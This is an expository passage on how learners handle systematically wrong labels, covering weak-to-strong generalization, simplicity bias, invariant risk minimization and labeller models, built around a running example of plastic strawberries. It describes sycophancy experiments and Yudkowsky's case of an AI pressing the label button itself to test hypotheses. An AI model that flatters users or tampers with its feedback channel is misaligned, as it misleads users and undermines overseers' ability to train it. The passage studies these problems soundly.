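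Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such demonstrations rely on partly artificial data because "feature" has no general definition. They rigorously define simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer and show that these networks have it. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* argues that the bias can do harm even in balanced data with no obvious shortcut, if one group of examples is more complex for the model than another.

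In the strawberry data, the simplest feature is probably "red and strawberry-shaped". It fits every label, including the wrong ones, and unlike the direct relation it does not require the learner to notice the moulding seam. The count in bits included an extra clause for plastic copies in the relation through the labeller. That is reasonable for a learner whose features already separate fruit from plastic, but a learner that starts from pixels has to learn the separation first, so the simplest rule for it is the one that reproduces the labeller's mistakes.

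Agents also learn shortcuts. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post, discusses an agent trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end. The post suggests that agents learn simpler goals because more parameter settings produce them, but it does not test this. One reader replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more.

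### More data can change the winner

Shah's networks kept to the shortcut, but networks do not always do so. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether description length predicts which feature a network will use. Apart from a constant, the expected cost of a rule $p$ on $N$ examples is

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the rule in bits and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label caused by its inaccuracy. As in the strawberry example, accuracy counts for more as $N$ grows.

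The networks had to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The images contained three kinds of clue:

- **Shape.** The shape of the digit determines the answer, so this is the clue that a user would want the network to rely on.
- **Colour.** The colour of the digit is easy to learn but predicts the label only in some environments, which are sources of data with their own correlations.
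- **Watermark.** A pattern at the edge of the image reveals which environment it came from. This helps prediction in training, but the network has to memorise many patterns to use it.

When colour competed with shape, networks used colour on small data sets and shape on large ones. When shape competed with the watermark, they used shape first and the watermark once they had enough data. Marty and colleagues calculated where each switch should occur, and across all their configurations the correlation between predicted and observed switch points was 0.976.

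This is good evidence that the bit count is a guide to real networks, with some reservations. Marty and colleagues estimate $L(p)$ from how quickly a network learns the feature, so the prediction already uses information about how networks train. The networks also moved gradually from one feature to the next, whereas the theory predicts a jump. In real tasks, features overlap and are much harder to tell apart.

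Shah's less accurate shortcut fits this account only if the training sets were too small to make the switch worthwhile, or if those networks were poor compressors. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct.

The results imply that a learner needs a moderate number of labels to find the direct relation. With too few it learns a crude shortcut, and with too many it becomes worthwhile to learn features that predict the labeller's mistakes. These features correspond to the watermark. A small data set thus acts as a rough complexity penalty. Marty and colleagues suggest that *pretraining*, an earlier round of training on broad data, lets a learner pick up complex features from fewer labelled examples, which should include features that predict people's mistakes.

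### A strong model with a weak labeller

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied learnable errors on a larger scale. Their team at OpenAI wanted to know what happens when people supervise a model more capable than they are. As a stand-in for the people they used a small language model, and a larger one as the student. The method has three steps:

1. Train the small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
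2. Train the large model on those labels, errors included, and measure its accuracy against the truth. This is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the strong ceiling.

The main result is the *performance gap recovered*, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes as

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

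A student that copies its labeller perfectly scores 0, and one that does as well as it would have with correct labels scores 1. In a side experiment on photographs, the labeller was 56.6 per cent accurate, the student was 64.2 per cent accurate, and the ceiling, which is the accuracy reached with correct labels, was 74.9 per cent. The student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the labeller and the ceiling, a score of about 0.42.

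The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Students almost always outperformed their labellers, by a margin that depended on the task.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | What increased it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks, such as questions on science or ethics | over 20% even with very weak labellers, often over 50% for the largest students | a confidence term: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest labeller and the largest student |
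| Chess puzzles (choosing the best move) | close to 0 with the smallest labellers, over 40% when labeller and student were close in size | a chain of models of increasing size, each labelling for the next |
| Predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer | about 10%, almost never over 20% | extra training on the conversations, without labels: 10 to 20 points |

The confidence term, added to the loss, reinforces the student's confident predictions even where they contradict the labels. It helps if those predictions are already more accurate than the labels, but it would also reinforce the student's confident mistakes. With small students, it did slightly worse than plain training.

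### Which errors the student copies

Students copied some of their labellers' errors. In all three tasks, Burns and colleagues found that under plain training, the student's agreement with the labeller was often noticeably higher than the labeller's accuracy. If a labeller is right in 70 per cent of cases and the student gives the same answer in 80 per cent, they can agree on correct answers in at most 70 per cent, so they must share an error in at least 10 per cent.

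More surprisingly, larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that another model's errors may be hard for a pretrained model to fit when data are limited. They expect that with unlimited data, plain training would produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero, as the first theorem by Friedl and colleagues would also imply.

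Burns and colleagues tested how the kind of error matters by training linear classifiers on the activations of a mid-sized language model. The labeller could use only some of the activations and the student could use all of them, so the student could copy the labeller exactly. The student did little better than the labeller and picked up its errors. When the researchers instead placed the same number of errors at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random errors to the labels of a restricted labeller, the student filtered out the random errors but kept the labeller's learnable ones, and ended up about as accurate as the labeller had been before the extra errors.

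The order of learning differed too. Networks can eventually memorise even random errors, but only one at a time. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned whole language models on sets of labels that had the same number of errors, but on different questions. With random errors, the student often kept improving throughout training. With a smaller model's errors, it often improved at first and then got worse as it learned them. When the errors fell on the longest questions, it got worse much sooner.

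*Early stopping*, which means ending training before the loss has stopped falling, can therefore protect against errors that are learned late. On the language benchmarks, stopping at the best moment recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. Burns and colleagues call this cheating because finding that moment required the true labels. Stopping when the student best matched the labeller's labels on fresh examples recovered 10 points less than stopping at the best moment. For predicting people's preferences, even stopping at the best moment gained only about 5 points.

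In the strawberry example, a designer could use the relabelled sample to choose when to stop training, though it contains few plastic strawberries. This works only if the network rejects plastic strawberries at some stage of training. If it first learns "red and strawberry-shaped", it accepts them from the beginning, and there is no good moment to stop.

Burns and colleagues also warn that their students may have found their labellers unusually hard to imitate. Pretraining on human writing gives a model a lot of practice at predicting people, but not at predicting small language models. To test the extreme case, the researchers added the labeller's verdict to each question, so that the students could simply copy it. The average PGR fell from around 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent. With the confidence term it fell from around 80 per cent to 4.6 per cent, though this varied widely between tasks.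 The good results in the main experiments therefore depended partly on the labeller being hard to model, and a human labeller may be easier for a capable model to predict.

### Making the concept easier to find

Burns and colleagues call a concept *salient* if the student already represents it clearly. They tried to make people's preferences between chatbot answers more salient by first training the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which answers people preferred. This produced the 10 to 20 points in the table. Combined with ideal early stopping, it let the student recover about 30 to 40 per cent of the gap. Some of the answers may have come from people or stronger models, so the text itself could have helped the student.

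Another experiment used *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations while the network stays fixed. On a group of language benchmarks, probes trained on correct labels were 72 per cent accurate, and fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82 per cent. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the weak labels before training the probe on correct ones, the probe's accuracy rose to 78 per cent.

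Training on the weak labels had made the true concept easier to read from the activations, despite the labels' errors. A network's outputs can therefore follow the labeller while its activations contain more accurate information about the true concept. Reading that information still required correct labels, which the designers of the strawberry learner would have only for the scenes they had checked.

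### Later tests and explanations

Later researchers have tried to explain why a student can outperform its labeller. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations: the student has greater capacity, its training includes stronger or different regularisation, or its training stops before it learns all the labeller's errors. It questions whether the student needs any such advantage, and studies a labeller and student that choose from the same set of linear functions.

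A result of a different kind, first derived by Charikar and colleagues (2024), relates the student's improvement to its disagreement with the teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives it as

$$\text{Error}_{\text{student}} \leq \text{Error}_{\text{teacher}} - (\text{Misfit} - \epsilon)$$

where the misfit measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's labels, and $\epsilon$ is a residual that vanishes in an ideal case. A student that fits the labels perfectly has no misfit, so the inequality promises it no improvement. The same paper objects that analyses of this type often assume the student can represent the true labelling function, without explaining why a larger student usually does better. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches compatible conclusions from its own error bounds.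 The teacher must be reasonably accurate and have well-calibrated confidence, and the student must not train on its labels for too long.

The composition of the data also matters. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) study data with a minority group, such as cows photographed away from pasture. In their theory, which covers a form of linear regression, a student with enough labels always outperforms the teacher if the minority group is as common in the examples the teacher labels as it was in the teacher's training data. If the proportions differ, the student may not outperform the teacher even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the difference grows. Experiments on image benchmarks supported this. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about improved the results across ten teacher–student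 pairs. For the strawberry learner, this suggests caution if plastic strawberries were rare when the labeller learned her job but are common in the scenes she now labels.

Some successes depend on discarding suspect labels. In *SwS* (2025), a language model improved at mathematics by training on answers from a generally weaker model. *SwS* attributes the gain to a filter that removed problems on which the two models consistently disagreed. Such a filter would remove many plastic strawberries if the learner already rejected them, but none if it had learned to accept them.

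### Models trained on human ratings

Chatbot developers often train a reward model to predict which of several answers people will prefer, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. In Burns and colleagues' experiment, the "correct" labels for this task were human preferences. A student with a PGR of 1 would therefore have matched a model trained directly on people's choices, and might share any systematic faults in those choices. If raters liked longer answers regardless of quality, a reward model could probably learn that preference early, since length is one of the easiest features of a text to detect.

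In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) explain such failures by arguing that training is likely to produce an undesirable habit if the habit is simple and reduces the training loss a lot. Their main example is sycophancy, which means agreeing with users even when they are wrong. They ran two small experiments to test a remedy that tells the model about its evaluator. The comparison groups without the remedy show what ordinary training does.

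Harris and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on slanted answers to political questions, some progressive and some conservative, in strong and moderate versions. Each pair of test prompts asked about one topic from opposing viewpoints. The model was even-handed on 82.0 per cent of pairs before this training and 49.8 per cent afterwards, so the opposite slants had not cancelled out. The grader was another language model, from the same family as the one that wrote the slanted answers, so they treat the figures as showing only the direction of the change.

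The other experiment dealt with sycophancy directly. A user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model had to judge whether the answer was correct. The reward depended on the simulated evaluator's suggestibility, a number $s$ that varied between 0.5 and 1.5 during training.

| | Model says the answer is correct | Model says the answer is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| The user is right | the larger of 1 and $s$ | 0 |
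| The user is wrong | $s$ | 1 |

The model in the comparison group had no access to $s$. If the values were evenly spread, agreeing with a wrong answer earned 1 on average, the same as correcting it, so a model that always agreed would earn the same average reward as one that always judged correctly. The model's rate of wrong agreement was 47.4 per cent before training and averaged 47.9 per cent after training, across nine separate runs. The model was already sycophantic before training, and the flawed reward did not favour correcting wrong answers over agreeing with them.

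## Changing the data so that the two relations disagree

In the arithmetic experiment, always agreeing earned the same average reward as judging correctly. Friedl and colleagues describe a similar tie. They call a training environment *ambiguous* when two objectives have the same optimal policies on every training distribution. To break the tie, designers need training cases where the two objectives require different answers. If the labels also contain learnable errors, new or corrected labels have to outweigh the old ones.

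### Correcting some of the hard cases

Suppose that in 50 of the 200 scenes with a plastic strawberry, someone picks up the object and corrects the label. The direct relation now fails to match 150 labels instead of 200. The relation through the labeller, which matched every label before, now fails to match the 50 corrected ones.

| Plastic strawberries with a corrected label | Labels the direct relation gets wrong | Labels the relation through the labeller gets wrong |
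|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 (2.0%) | 0 |
| 50 | 150 (1.5%) | 50 (0.5%) |
| 100 | 100 (1.0%) | 100 (1.0%) |
| 150 | 50 (0.5%) | 150 (1.5%) |
| 200 | 0 | 200 (2.0%) |

Fifty corrections are therefore too few. A learner scored on its probabilities would do best to call any plastic strawberry real with 75 per cent confidence. Counting bits leads to the same conclusion. The direct relation now needs a list of about 1,120 bits, while the relation through the labeller needs about 160 to pick out the 50 corrected scenes among the 200 plastic strawberries. Modelling the labeller is worthwhile if it takes less than about 960 bits, down from 1,410, and the extra clause for plastic copies might take only 30.

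The learner switches to the direct relation once more than half of the plastic strawberries have correct labels. Designers who cannot check that many can give each corrected scene more weight in the loss. At four times the usual weight, the 50 corrected scenes add 200 to the rival's loss, while the 150 uncorrected scenes add 150 to the direct relation's loss. If the designers know that plastic is the problem, they can also leave the uncorrected scenes out of training. Adding a new plastic strawberry with a correct label is half as effective as correcting an old one, because it adds an error to the rival without removing one from the direct relation.

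Finding the hard cases may take more work than labelling them. If 2 per cent of scenes contain a plastic strawberry, someone who checks scenes at random needs about 2,500 checks to find 50, though the search gets much easier once they know what to look for.

This method assumes that the checker is right and that the network learns a general rule from the corrections. A large network could memorise the 50 scenes and go on accepting every other plastic strawberry. Its training loss would fall, but it would still fail on held-out plastic strawberries. Average accuracy would hardly reveal the failure, since a learner that accepts every plastic strawberry is still right about 98 per cent of the original scenes. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in benchmarks. Models that do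 better on familiar data often do better on unfamiliar data too, but this pattern can be an artefact of pooling dissimilar examples.

Ordinary training also makes poor use of a few hard cases. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, altered two image benchmarks so that an irrelevant attribute predicted every training label. In one, Waterbirds, all the waterbirds appeared over water and all the landbirds over land. Lee and colleagues then supplied 4 to 128 labelled examples from the setting where the model would be used, and measured *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever group of images the model handles worst. Retraining only the network's last layer on a balanced set of these examples needed far fewer of them than adding hard cases to the ordinary training data. With 128 labels, both approaches did worse than Lee and colleagues' own method did with four.

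Fewer cases are needed if they are chosen carefully. Preference data consist of pairs of answers, each with a judgement of which is better, and a tie between a long answer and a short one is evidence that length should not count. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) added 100 selected ties to such a data set. Accuracy rose from 71.0 to 80.2 per cent on test pairs where the misleading features carried no information, while a comparison method needed 300 ties to reach that level. With the full pool of ties, accuracy on the original distribution fell from 86.0 to 84.2 per cent, because the misleading features helped predict the winner there. A strawberry learner that switched to the direct relation would likewise match fewer of the labeller's original labels.

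Corrections for one kind of shortcut may help with others. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models on examples where a familiar association gives the wrong answer, then tested them on kinds of association that the fine-tuning had not covered. Both models improved as the share of such examples rose, but they became less accurate on ordinary images. The paper suggests that they may have relied on shortcuts to do well on those images. By analogy, training on plastic strawberries might help a model with wax ones but make it somewhat less accurate on everything else.

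### Finding the cases on which candidate rules differ

If the designers do not know which cases are hard, they can train several rules and see where the rules disagree. Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, uses a network with two or more output branches, or *heads*, that share the same features. Every head has to fit the training labels. The method also needs unlabelled cases from the setting where the model will be used, and it trains the heads to make statistically independent predictions on them. With two heads, the total loss is

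$$\mathcal{L}(f_1) + \mathcal{L}(f_2) + \alpha\, I(f_1; f_2) + \beta\,\big(G(f_1) + G(f_2)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly a head fits the training labels, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of the other terms. $I$ is the mutual information between the two heads' predictions, which is zero when knowing one prediction does not help to guess the other. The $G$ terms stop a head from giving every unlabelled case the same answer.

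Lee and colleagues imagine training photographs that show cows on grass and camels on sand. One head might learn to recognise the animal and another the background, and the two would disagree about a cow in the desert. A person labels a few of the cases with the most disagreement, and the designers keep the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues aimed for independence rather than maximum disagreement because a head could disagree completely with another by using the same features and always giving the opposite answer.

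Methods that learn a single rule did no better than guessing on the paired digits and vehicles from Shah and colleagues when the two always matched in training and the vehicle was the intended feature. DivDis exceeded 75 per cent accuracy, and one label was enough to find the better of its heads. On the altered Waterbirds data, its worst-group accuracy was 82.4 per cent, compared with 36.0 per cent for two independently trained networks given the same selection step. DivDis did poorly on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Its worst-group accuracy on the standard version of that benchmark was 55.0 per cent. A competing method reached 81.1 per cent when tuned on worst-group accuracy, but only 40.6 per cent when tuned on average accuracy.

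DivDis searches among the rules that fit the training data almost perfectly. For a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, this set is

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{f : \mathcal{L}(f) \leq \varepsilon\}$$

The direct relation in the running example disagrees with 2 per cent of the labels, so it belongs to the set only if the tolerance is at least 2 per cent. Even then, training the heads to fit the labels pushes them all towards the labeller's mistakes. DivDis is therefore better suited to ambiguous labels than to wrong ones. It could help if the training set consisted of the 9,800 correctly labelled scenes and plastic strawberries appeared only in the unlabelled scenes.

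Independence is also a poor fit for this example. The labeller recognises every real strawberry, so the two rules can disagree only about fakes. The rules' predictions cannot be independent unless every unlabelled scene looks to her like a strawberry or none contains a real one. The designers could get around this by adding real strawberries that she would reject, such as white ones.

Experiments also show this sensitivity to the unlabelled data. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, varied how often the intended rule and the shortcut agreed on the unlabelled images. DivDis worked best when the two agreed half the time, while D-BAT, which trains its rules to disagree as much as possible, worked best when the intended rule and the shortcut never agreed. At other rates of agreement, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage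 points. Using the second-best combination of network design and pretraining lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and learning more than two rules did not meaningfully improve it.

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, loosen the assumption. ACE trains the heads to disagree more confidently, but only on the cases where they already disagree most. Designers need only supply a lower bound on how often the intended concepts differ. With a bound of 10 per cent, ACE was the best method when the true rate was also 10 per cent. With a bound of 50 per cent, it was the best at true rates of 50 per cent or more but did poorly below that. One variant does not require disagreements to be equally common in both directions, which would suit the strawberry example. ACE still leaves a set of candidate rules, and someone must supply correct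 labels to choose among them.

### Asking in words instead of by experiment

If the original labeller answers the final query, she may choose the wrong rule. She might mark the plastic strawberry on which the two heads disagree as real, and the designers would then keep the head that imitates her. Yudkowsky raises this objection against ambiguity identification by an AI that tests its hypotheses on real examples. Suppose the AI wants to know whether a positive label means "User2 thinks of a strawberry" or "something presses the button". It could press the button itself while she is looking at a scarf, and the positive label would support the second hypothesis. Such an experiment always favours the later link in the causal chain, because it interferes with the channel that was supposed to carry information about what people want.

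Yudkowsky suggests that the AI describe the alternatives to its users in words, or describe an imagined case in detail from several viewpoints, without creating it. A person who would mistake a plastic strawberry for a real one can still answer "no" when asked whether a plastic copy counts. One such answer could settle all 200 disputed scenes with far less work than examining them one at a time.

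However, the learner has to represent the difference and describe it accurately. A human simulator would describe the plastic object as a strawberry, so the useful question would never come up. Designers can test for this by asking the learner to describe objects they have already examined. If its descriptions of known plastic strawberries do not mention plastic, asking in words will not help.

### Requiring the same rule in every environment

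Data from several sources can also separate an intended feature from a shortcut, provided the shortcut is more reliable in some sources than in others. *Invariant Risk Minimization* proposes features for which one classifier is optimal in every source, or *environment*. Let $\Phi$ compute features from the input, let $w$ turn them into a prediction, and let $R^e$ be the average loss in environment $e$. The objective, known as IRM, is

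$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \text{ for every } e$$

Ordinary training minimises only the sum. The condition excludes features that would need a different classifier in each environment. The nested minimisation is difficult, so a practical version called IRMv1 replaces the condition with a penalty that grows when rescaling the classifier would quickly reduce the loss in one environment.

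*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes the standard test, which uses coloured digits. Digits from 0 to 4 start with one label and digits from 5 to 9 with the other, and a quarter of the labels are then flipped at random. The colour, red or green, matches the final label except in 20 per cent of cases in the first training environment, 10 per cent in the second and 90 per cent in the test environment. A rule based on the digit alone would therefore be 75 per cent accurate in every environment, while a rule based on colour alone would be 80 and 90 per cent accurate in the two training environments and 10 per cent accurate in the test environment.

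| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the digit's shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Uses the digit's colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |

Ordinary training tends to use colour because it predicts the training labels better. IRM should reject colour because the reliability of colour changes. The best possible invariant rule is 75 per cent accurate everywhere.

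*Invariant Risk Minimization* presents this task as support for the method, but later tests were less favourable. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran the original code on its own coloured digits, divided either into four environments with a fixed colour for each label or into two with colours in ratios of 60 to 40 and 40 to 60. In both cases IRM did no better than ordinary training, while a network trained on greyscale images worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) swapped the clues, making colour reliable and shape unreliable, and IRMv1 failed most clearly in this version. Its success on the original task may therefore depend partly on which clue is stable.

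Even a perfect version of IRM could learn the wrong relation from human labels. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) treats its digit labels as the output of a human labelling function with added noise, so the stable relation runs from the image to the person's judgement. In the running example, suppose the designers collect scenes in several rooms, but the same labeller judges all of them and always takes plastic strawberries for real ones. The rule "she will take it for a strawberry" then predicts the labels perfectly in every room, while the direct relation is less accurate in rooms with more plastic strawberries, so IRM would favour the relation through the labeller.

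The environments therefore need to differ in how the labeller errs. In one, she could judge from the webcam, and in another she could pick up the object. The label for a plastic strawberry would change between environments, while the label for a real one would stay the same. If the labeller makes the same systematic mistake in every environment, the learner will score equally well in all of them and still accept plastic strawberries once deployed. A learner could also use differences between several labellers to estimate each one's errors, but that requires an explicit model of the labellers.

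### Marking the objects that matter

The greyscale network succeeded because someone already knew that colour was irrelevant and removed it. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) lets teachers supply this kind of knowledge when they show a robot arm how to do a task. The teacher's actions serve as the labels. If a cup always stands beside a bowl in the demonstrations, the robot may learn to reach for the place beside the bowl rather than for the cup.

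Teachers stick small markers on the objects that matter and say what they are doing, for example "pick up the cup". Training has two phases:

1. Software uses the markers and the spoken words to find the relevant objects in the camera images, then blacks out everything else. The robot learns features from these masked images, along with a policy that imitates the teacher. Some of the features must also match the positions of the markers.
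2. The robot learns to obtain the same features from the full images, so that it no longer needs markers or speech.

For the second phase, let $x$ be the state of the arm, $y$ the full image and $y'$ the masked one. The first network $f$ stays fixed while a second network $c$ learns to minimise

$$\sum \lVert f(x, y') - c(x, y) \rVert^2$$

In one simulated task, the robot had to pick up a red block, which was always on the left or right of the table in the demonstrations. After 120 demonstrations, the robot trained with CIVIL almost always succeeded with blocks in the centre, whereas the comparison methods succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time. Dai and colleagues also placed misleading objects in four tasks on a real kitchen table. For example, a yellow cup stood behind the button during training but not necessarily during testing. CIVIL outperformed both comparison methods in all four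 tasks.

Giving the extra information took little time. Ten participants each had five minutes to teach a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. They gave about nine demonstrations on average with markers and speech, and about eleven without. Dai and colleagues then trained robots on these demonstrations, using equal amounts of teaching time for each condition. The success rate was above 77 per cent with the extra information and about 40 per cent without it. These rates come from nine test arrangements and three training runs. Eight of the participants had interacted with robots before.

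The method assumes that teachers identify everything relevant. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a teacher may forget an important object or mention an irrelevant one. If the teacher forgets an important object, the masked images hide information the robot needs, and the robot will probably fail when that object moves.

In Yudkowsky's scene, a mask around the pedestal would hide the banana peel, User2 and the button, so the learner could no longer use them to predict the labels. The mask would not help with plastic strawberries, because they would still be visible and their labels would still be wrong. A mask separates relevant objects from irrelevant ones, but the running example requires the learner to use the right property of a single object.

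### Telling the model how each label arose

Designers can also leave the labels unchanged and add a description of how each one was produced. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris et al., August 2026) puts a description of the evaluator in every training prompt. After training, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in the training data. The model can learn to reproduce the labeller's mistakes in response to the description, and the designers hope that it stops making them when the description changes.

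In the experiment with slanted political answers, each training prompt named the slant of its answer, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. At test time, the prompt described an unbiased evaluator. The model was even-handed on 64.8 per cent of the test pairs, compared with 49.8 per cent after ordinary training on the same answers. A control trained with shuffled descriptions, which no longer matched the answers, scored 49.4 per cent, so the gain came from the content of the descriptions, not just from longer prompts.

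The model scored 82.0 per cent before this training, so the method recovered a little less than half of the drop caused by the slanted data. Harris and colleagues point out that this comparison does not answer their main question, which is how well a model can recover when its training data are biased. The model also refused requests more often before the training. Still, a developer who could leave out the slanted data would have got a more even-handed model by doing so.

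In the arithmetic experiment, the prompt gave the evaluator's suggestibility as a percentage, with 100 per cent corresponding to $s = 1.5$. Training used values from 33 to 100 per cent, and the final test used 0 per cent. The results are averages over nine runs.

| Training | Agreed with wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled descriptions | 47.6% | 48.4% |
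| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Six of the nine runs with correct descriptions learned to respond strongly to them. The other three stayed as sycophantic as the model was at the start. If those three agreed with wrong answers about 47 per cent of the time, the other six did so about 9 per cent of the time. A developer could detect this failure by varying the description and checking whether the answers change, but would need problems with known answers to tell whether they improve.

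This was a fairly gentle test of extrapolation. Correct judgement already earned more in training whenever $s$ was below 1, that is, for descriptions below about 67 per cent. The model could learn to judge correctly from descriptions between 33 and 67 per cent, and then had to keep doing so down to 0. Harris and colleagues also tested the model every 50 steps at $s = 0.25$, outside the training range, to decide which saved version to keep. This presumably helped, and it depended on having problems whose true answers they knew. The political experiment required more extrapolation, because no training answer came with an "unbiased" description.

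For the strawberry learner, the descriptions might be "judged from a webcam picture" and "judged with the object in hand". The designers would then ask the learner for the verdict of someone who had cut the object open. The data must contain labels of varying reliability, because the learner can ignore a description that is the same for every scene.

Harris and colleagues discuss two objections. The first is that the descriptions may be inaccurate and the learner may reproduce the inaccuracy. They reply that describing how a label arose is easier than producing the right label. The second is that the learner may treat the ideal evaluator as implausible and answer as the real evaluators it knows would. Harris and colleagues expect a model to take even hypothetical evaluators somewhat seriously, but they are uncertain and say the problem deserves more attention.

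*Inoculation prompting* also changes the training prompt, but in the opposite direction. Harris and colleagues attribute it to Wichers and colleagues and to Tan and colleagues, both in 2025. The designers add an instruction that asks for or justifies the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when the model is used. In the running example, each scene with a plastic strawberry could carry the instruction "count anything that looks like a strawberry". The wrong label is then a correct response to the instruction, so training on it puts less pressure on the learner to change what it does without the instruction.

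Inoculation doesn't require a range of better and worse evaluators, but the designers must know which behaviour they want to exclude. In the strawberry example, they would already have to know about the plastic, and if they could identify those scenes, they could simply correct the labels. Inoculation makes more sense when they know the kind of mistake but cannot find or fix every instance, as with sycophancy. Evaluation-Conditioned Training is meant to learn from the weak labels as well, by relating changes in the evaluator to changes in the verdict. Harris and colleagues leave a direct comparison of the two methods to future work.

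## Modelling the labeller separately

Evaluation-Conditioned Training puts information about the labeller in the learner's input, while an older approach models the labeller with a separate component. The learner predicts a hidden true label, the component turns it into the label that this labeller would record, and only the second prediction has to match the training data. If this works, the component captures the labeller's habits, and the designers can discard it after training.

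### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the standard version of this idea for patient records. Several doctors may record different answers from the same patient, and Dawid and Skene wanted to estimate each doctor's error rates without knowing the true answers.

Their model has a table of error rates for each labeller. The entry $\pi^r_{cl}$ is the probability that labeller $r$ gives label $l$ when the truth is $c$. The model also includes $p_c$, the prevalence of each true label $c$. It assumes that labellers err independently given the truth, so if you know the true label, one labeller's answer doesn't help you predict another's.

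The truth and the tables are both unknown, but each is easy to estimate from the other. The procedure, an example of *expectation–maximisation* or EM, therefore alternates between them:

1. Make a rough guess at the true labels, for example from the share of votes for each label.
2. Use the current guess to estimate each labeller's error rates and the prevalence.
3. Use the tables and the prevalence to calculate new probabilities for the true labels.
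4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

If $y^r_n$ is the label that labeller $r$ gave to scene $n$, and $q_n(c)$ is the current probability that its true label is $c$, the two main steps are

$$\pi^r_{cl} = \frac{\sum_n q_n(c)\,[y^r_n = l]}{\sum_n q_n(c)} \qquad\qquad q_n(c) \propto p_c \prod_r \pi^r_{c,\,y^r_n}$$

The square bracket equals 1 if the labeller gave label $l$ and 0 otherwise. The product on the right depends on the independence assumption.

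*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which the model's most probable label differs from the majority's. Category 1 makes up 20 per cent of items and category 2 the rest. Two mediocre annotators choose category 1 and a better one chooses category 2. The model gives category 2 a probability of 89 per cent. If the categories were equally common, the probability would still be 66 per cent, so the annotators' tables alone are enough to favour category 2.

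The tables also make biased labellers useful. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that someone who always answers a yes-or-no question wrongly provides as much information as someone who always answers correctly. A labeller whose answers are unrelated to the truth has no effect on the result.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared Dawid–Skene with majority voting in a simulation with twelve annotators, two of whom did worse than guessing. Dawid–Skene was right on 88.2 per cent of items with three labels per item and 97.0 per cent with seven, compared with 81.2 and 91.0 per cent for majority voting. When mediocre annotators replaced the two bad ones, the advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points. The simulated annotators presumably erred independently, which favours Dawid–Skene.

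Dawid and Skene describe EM as a "slow but sure" way to find the best-fitting tables, but *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) says it is hard in general to tell how good the solution is. EM can settle on tables that no small change would improve, even though quite different ones would fit better.

### Three labellers and the plastic strawberries

Suppose three labellers are each right 90 per cent of the time and err independently. The majority is wrong when at least two of them err, which has a probability of

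$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

More labellers quickly reduce this 2.8 per cent. They make no difference to the plastic strawberries if every labeller takes every one of them for real. For the running example, the expected numbers of wrong majorities are:

| Labellers | Among the 9,800 other scenes | Among the 200 plastic strawberries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 980 | 200 |
| 3 | 274 | 200 |
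| 5 | 84 | 200 |
| 7 | 27 | 200 |

Dawid–Skene would not correct the last column. If half the scenes contain real strawberries, three positive labels imply a strawberry with probability $0.9^3/(0.9^3 + 0.1^3)$, or about 99.9 per cent. The model treats three copies of one mistake as independent evidence, so it assigns this high probability to the wrong answer.

### Noise matrices and removable layers

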